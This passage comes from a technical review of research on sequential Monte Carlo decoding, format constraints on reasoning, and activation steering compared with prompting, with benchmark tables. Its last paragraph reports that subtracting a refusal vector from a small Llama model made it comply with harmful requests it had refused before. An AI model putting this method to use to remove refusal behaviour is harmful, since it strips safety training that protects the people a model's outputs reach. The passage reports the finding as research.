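Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied a general statistical method to this problem. The software writes several versions of a response side by side and repeats three steps:

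1. **Extend.** It adds a token to each partial text, using masking.
2. **Reweight.** It lowers the weight of texts for which the mask removed a lot of probability.
3. **Resample.** It draws a new set of texts in proportion to their weights, so promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running an unfinished program on a test case. Each text's weight w changes by

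w ← w × L_t × Φ(y_≤t) / Φ(y_<t)

where L_t is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens, and Φ is the score from the extra check.

Suppose the software writes ten versions of the lamp's colour, nine beginning with "bl" and one with "te". At the next token, L_t is 0.01 for each of the nine and 0.9 for the other. The nine have a total weight of 0.09 and the other has a weight of 0.9, so resampling picks "teal" 91% of the time. But there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten begins with "te", in which case they all end up as "blush". Using more versions reduces this risk but takes more computation.

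Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten texts at a time, using versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. The molecule scores measure how drug-like the molecules are, and the other scores measure accuracy. The data science task did not use a grammar.

| Task | No constraint | Masking | Masking, reweighted | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a goal in a planning language | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
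| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |
| Data science programs | 0.213 | – | – | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |

Correcting the distortion alone had a modest effect. Most of the improvement on planning and molecules came from the extra checks, which provide information about content that a grammar can't. With the full method, small models beat models more than eight times larger in three of the four tasks. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model also has to write ten texts instead of one.

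### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. The reasoning tasks were solving school maths problems, a puzzle about the last letters of names, and tracking swapped objects. But JSON often helped on classification tasks, probably because it limited the possible answers.

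One cause was the order of the fields. On the letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

Kurt, of .txt, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. The JSON prompt he examined told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. Tam and colleagues had also used another model to extract the final answers. On one set of Llama 3 8B's plain-text responses, measured accuracy was 57% when the other model extracted the answers, 35% with a strict search pattern and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

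Kurt then reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Accuracy on maths was 78% with enforcement and 77% without, compared with 77% and 73% on letters, and 44% and 41% on swapped objects. His company has an interest in the result, but Castillo (2024) independently reached the same conclusion for this model in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*.

The result did not hold for GPT-4o mini. In Castillo's test, the model solved 95.1% of the swapped-object problems in plain text and 89.8% with an enforced schema when the prompt contained no examples. With three examples, it solved 92.7% and 65.9%. The differences on the other two tasks were small.

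Kurt's maths and letter prompts asked for JSON in both conditions, so those comparisons measure only the effect of enforcement. Asking for JSON could itself make the model reason worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately, using maths, science and logic questions with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The table gives accuracy in free text and the average change in percentage points, with reasoning traces off.

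| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Across the six models with public weights, requesting a format in a prompt with examples lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Better sampling methods could therefore recover only a small part of the loss. Model size made little difference within the Qwen3 family. Of the four commercial models, the older GPT-5 nano lost accuracy when asked for a format, but the three newer ones did not. GPT-5.4 nano did badly only when the software enforced formats other than JSON.

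Other results from 2026 differ on what causes the drop in performance. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, requesting JSON had little effect, but enforcing a grammar lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 25.3. Yet Geng and colleagues found that enforcement slightly raised Llama 3.1 8B's maths accuracy, from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. Differences in the schema and prompt probably explain much of this disagreement.

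*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that formats hurt performance only when a task is already near the limit of a model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 lost up to 36 points. But Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests, so general ability alone does not predict how much a format will lower a model's score.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

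The simplest precaution is to put a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema. The software can also leave the reasoning unconstrained and enforce the format only in the answer. A third method uses two requests. The model answers in free text, and then the same model or another one converts the answer to the required format.

Tam and colleagues found that using two requests gave most models almost the same accuracy as plain text. Lee and colleagues report that using either two requests or a reasoning trace recovered most of the lost accuracy.

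For writing tasks, the second request mattered more than the reasoning trace. Without a trace, Qwen3 32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, a format for typeset documents, but by only 0.5 when it wrote freely and converted the text in a second request. With a trace, the drops were 8.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

A second request takes more time and can introduce mistakes. In Tam and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B sometimes made errors during conversion. When SmolLM3 3B used a reasoning trace, converting its text to LaTeX afterwards lowered its writing score by 12.9 points, about twice the loss from writing in LaTeX directly.

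## Does editing a model's internal activations control it better than a prompt?

Enforcing a format limits which tokens a model can choose. Activation steering acts earlier, by adding a list of numbers called a steering vector to the model's activations to push the text towards a concept such as formality. PPLM also changed activations, but it had to calculate new changes before every token, whereas a developer calculates a steering vector once and reuses it.

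### Making and adding a steering vector

The simplest method, difference of means, starts with two sets of texts, such as formal and casual emails. The developer runs the model on both sets, records the activations h at one layer and subtracts the casual average from the formal one:

v = mean(h_formal) − mean(h_casual)

During generation, software replaces each activation h at that layer with

h + αv

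where α sets the strength.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the formal emails have activations of (4, 1) and (2, 1), and the casual ones have (1, 3) and (1, 1). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so v is (2, −1). The model is about to begin an email, and its activation is (1, 2). If the later layers use the first number as the logit for "Dear" and the second as the logit for "Hi", the probability of "Dear" is 27%. With α = 0.5, the activation becomes (2, 1.5) and the probability rises to 62%. With α = 1, it becomes (3, 1) and the probability is 88%.

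A large α damages the text because the added vector outweighs everything else in the activation. Models usually rescale activations to a standard length before using them, so an activation's direction matters more than its length. In the example, h and v have the same length, so at α = 5 the sum h + αv is within 12 degrees of v, whatever the direction of h. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same input whether the email is about a lamp or a funeral.

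*Why Steering Works* (2026) describes this as pushing activations out of the region the model learned to handle in training. It assumes that quality falls with distance from that region, and quality does fall this way in tests of steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that stronger steering made responses less relevant to the request with every method they tried.

The vector also picks up any other difference between the two sets of texts. If most of the formal emails are about insurance, v will push the model towards insurance too. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) by taking about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. The score of a vector made by averaging fell by 46%. Their method removes directions along which other concepts vary more than the target does, and its score fell by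 12%.

### Broad qualities and exact wording

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with activation steering on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts from three domains (personality, sentiment and features of language) at three levels of detail. For example, a model must express autonomy at the first level, express it through the speaker's own choices at the second, and use the word "self-authored" at the third.

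GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 0 to 4 on the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

One low rating pulls this score down sharply. Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2.

On Gemma 2 9B, a prompt describing the concept averaged 3.10. The best activation method, RePS, averaged 2.56. It trains a vector on pairs of responses, one that expresses the concept and one that does not. Difference of means averaged 1.98. The prompt's lead over RePS was larger on the other two models. The scores for Gemma 2 9B at each level, averaged over the three domains, were:

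| Method | Broad concept | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |

(The paper's text says that difference of means fell from 2.76 to 0.07, probably because those averages include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns.)

For broad concepts, both activation methods did as well as the prompt. Adding three examples to the prompt made it clearly better than both methods on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not on Gemma.

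For exact wording, difference of means was barely better than no steering, and making the vector stronger did not help. When the researchers tuned the strength for each concept on Gemma, the lowest value was best for 18 of the 24 exact-wording concepts. This is probably because the vector is an average over whole texts. If a 100-token response includes "self-authored" once, only a few tokens differ, so the phrase hardly affects the average. Adding the same vector at every token is also a poor way to get one phrase into one place.

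### AxBench and later methods

AxBench had already found prompts more effective in January 2025. Wu, Arora and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2 and scored the outputs with a similar harmonic mean, from 0 to 2. Prompts averaged 0.894, compared with 0.239 for difference of means. Many of the concepts were narrow, which may partly explain the size of the gap.

Sparse autoencoders averaged only 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this result was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, the scores came close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. But LoRA averaged 0.615 on AxBench, so this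 does not put sparse autoencoders ahead of prompts.

Later methods improved more. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a written description of the concept. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to copy what a successful prompt does inside the model. They ran the same response through the model with and without the steering prompt and compared the activations. The prompt changed the activations of some tokens a great deal and hardly affected others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes every token by the same amount. Their method, PSR, therefore calculates a separate strength for each token:

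h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The software learns v, w and b by making the steered activations match those produced by the prompt. The most successful version, A-PSR, does this at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte list these AxBench scores, from the part of the test built around layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
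| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

A-PSR beat the prompt on both models because it expressed the concepts more strongly, but on the smaller model its responses were noticeably less relevant to the request.

AxBench's score also leaves out many side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including A-PSR and HyperSteer, on the same two models, and added tests of knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests. No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt without also causing larger side effects overall. For requests in languages other than English, steering often still produced the concept, but fluency and relevance suffered more. The overall measure combines many kinds of side effect, so a developer who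 cares about only one of them might prefer a different method.

Xenos and colleagues report better results for steering. On Gemma 2 9B, their method scored 92.2 out of 100 on TruthfulQA, compared with 71.9 for a prompt. It scored 82.4 on personality traits, compared with 70.4 for a prompt, and 89.4 on emotions, compared with 76.7. Their method also beat prompts on these three tests with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but prompts did better on AxBench.

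The comparison was set up in steering's favour, because the researchers tuned the steering settings for each concept but prompted the model with only a short, general instruction to bring in the concept. That prompt lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score from 79.5, so a better prompt would probably have narrowed the gap. In a study with 23 human raters, the steering methods ranked in the same order as they did with the automated judge, but the study did not include prompting.

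### Which concepts respond to steering?

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a way to tell in advance whether a steering vector will work. The logit lens takes the step that converts a model's last-layer activations into logits and applies it to an earlier layer, which shows the token the model would rank highest if it stopped there. Billa measured how often this token was the correct answer to simple prompts about 24 concepts, such as whether a place is in Europe or Asia. In five models, accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering's largest effect on the target word's probability.

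The explanation is that the conversion C is roughly linear:

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

Adding v to the activation therefore adds v's logits to the model's. If those logits favour the target word, steering makes the word more likely.

Detecting a concept in a layer's activations does not guarantee that editing them will change the output. In Gemma 2 2B, a trained classifier could identify the answer with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Steering at the middle layer, a common choice, also failed to change the model's answer from London to Paris. At layer 22 of 26, the same method made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

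Part of the correlation is trivial, because concepts with an accuracy of zero had almost no steering effect. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B. The answers were single words, so the method may not predict how well a vector controls tone.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. Models can also be easier to steer in one direction than in the other. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that vectors for cities, people and objects had stronger effects than vectors for abstract ideas. This is compatible with the poor SteerEval results for exact wording, because a text can evoke Paris with many different words.

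### Do larger models respond better?

Billa also compared five models from the Pythia family. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the model with 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 in those with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion. These counts are predictions, because Billa classed a concept as steerable if its logit lens accuracy was above 0.1. When Billa steered the models, the target word's probability rose by an average of 0.011 in the smallest and 0.037 in the largest. But it rose by 0.038 in the second smallest, which has 410 million parameters, so the effect did not increase steadily with size.

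In other studies, steering worked better on smaller models. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that the effect of steering shrank as models grew. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared two OLMo models in 16 set-ups. The 7-billion-parameter model did significantly better in eight of them, and the 32-billion-parameter model in two.

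Wu, Zhao and Chen show that the choice of measurements can easily create such a trend. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect of steering appeared to grow steadily with size when they used a fixed α, a fixed layer and a simple measure of the target word's probability. But the steering vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's, with no clear relation to model size, so the same α can push one model more than twice as hard as another.

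They then made the push a fixed share c of the activation's length:

h + c‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The researchers chose the layer and c using some concepts and tested them on others. They also measured how much more likely the target became relative to a control, such as Paris relative to Tokyo. Steering still had a significant effect at every model size, but the effect no longer changed significantly with size. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 with each doubling of size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate increase is still possible.

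Correcting any one of the strength, the measure, or the choice of layer and strength was enough to remove the apparent trend, so unequal strengths were not its only cause.

Billa counted steerable concepts without steering the models, so this problem does not affect those counts. It could affect the measured rise in probability, because Billa added the vectors without adjusting for the length of the activations. So there is no good evidence that models become steadily easier or harder to steer as they grow. Steering still works in large models. Wu, Zhao and Chen found significant effects in all five models they tested in the range of 24 to 72 billion parameters.

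Prompts worked much better on the larger Gemma model. In the AxBench table, the score for prompting rose by 0.34 from the 2B to the 9B version, while the score for difference of means rose by 0.14.

### When steering is useful

Steering can switch the language of a response. Language suits a constant push because it affects almost every word. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested this on seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. In one test on Qwen 3.5 2B, a vector pointing from English to Chinese made 99.4% of the characters Chinese. A random vector of the same length produced only 2.7%, so the result depended on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model.

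Steering towards English worked at more layers than steering away from it. Responses could keep their meaning at suitable settings, but strong steering at late layers often made them repetitive. The responses had at most 40 tokens, so these tests do not measure how well the method works on long texts.

Another advantage is that a developer can adjust the strength without rewriting anything, for example by raising α a little to make a chatbot slightly warmer. A prompt has no such setting. The developer still needs to test α for each concept and model, because doubling it does not necessarily double the warmth, and the effect eventually declines as α increases.

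Steering may also remain effective for longer in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B and counted the replies that were both fluent and on the requested concept. The share fell from 93% to 80% with their steering method and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. They tested only five concepts, and simpler steering methods did far worse than the prompt.

Developers can combine prompting with activation steering. Heyman and Vandeputte tested both on format instructions from IFEval. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of the instructions with a prompt, at most 71.9% with steering alone and 93.1% with both. Its coherence hardly changed. Three other models also followed more instructions with the same kind of steering added to the prompt, but their coherence scores fell by 2 to 6 points out of 100.

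All of this requires access to the model's activations, a limitation that *HyperSteer* notes prompting does not have. People who run a model with public weights and companies that run their own models can therefore use the method, but customers of a service that only accepts and returns text cannot. The same access makes it possible to undo safety training. When Billa subtracted the vector for refusal from a small Llama model, the model complied with harmful requests it had previously refused.
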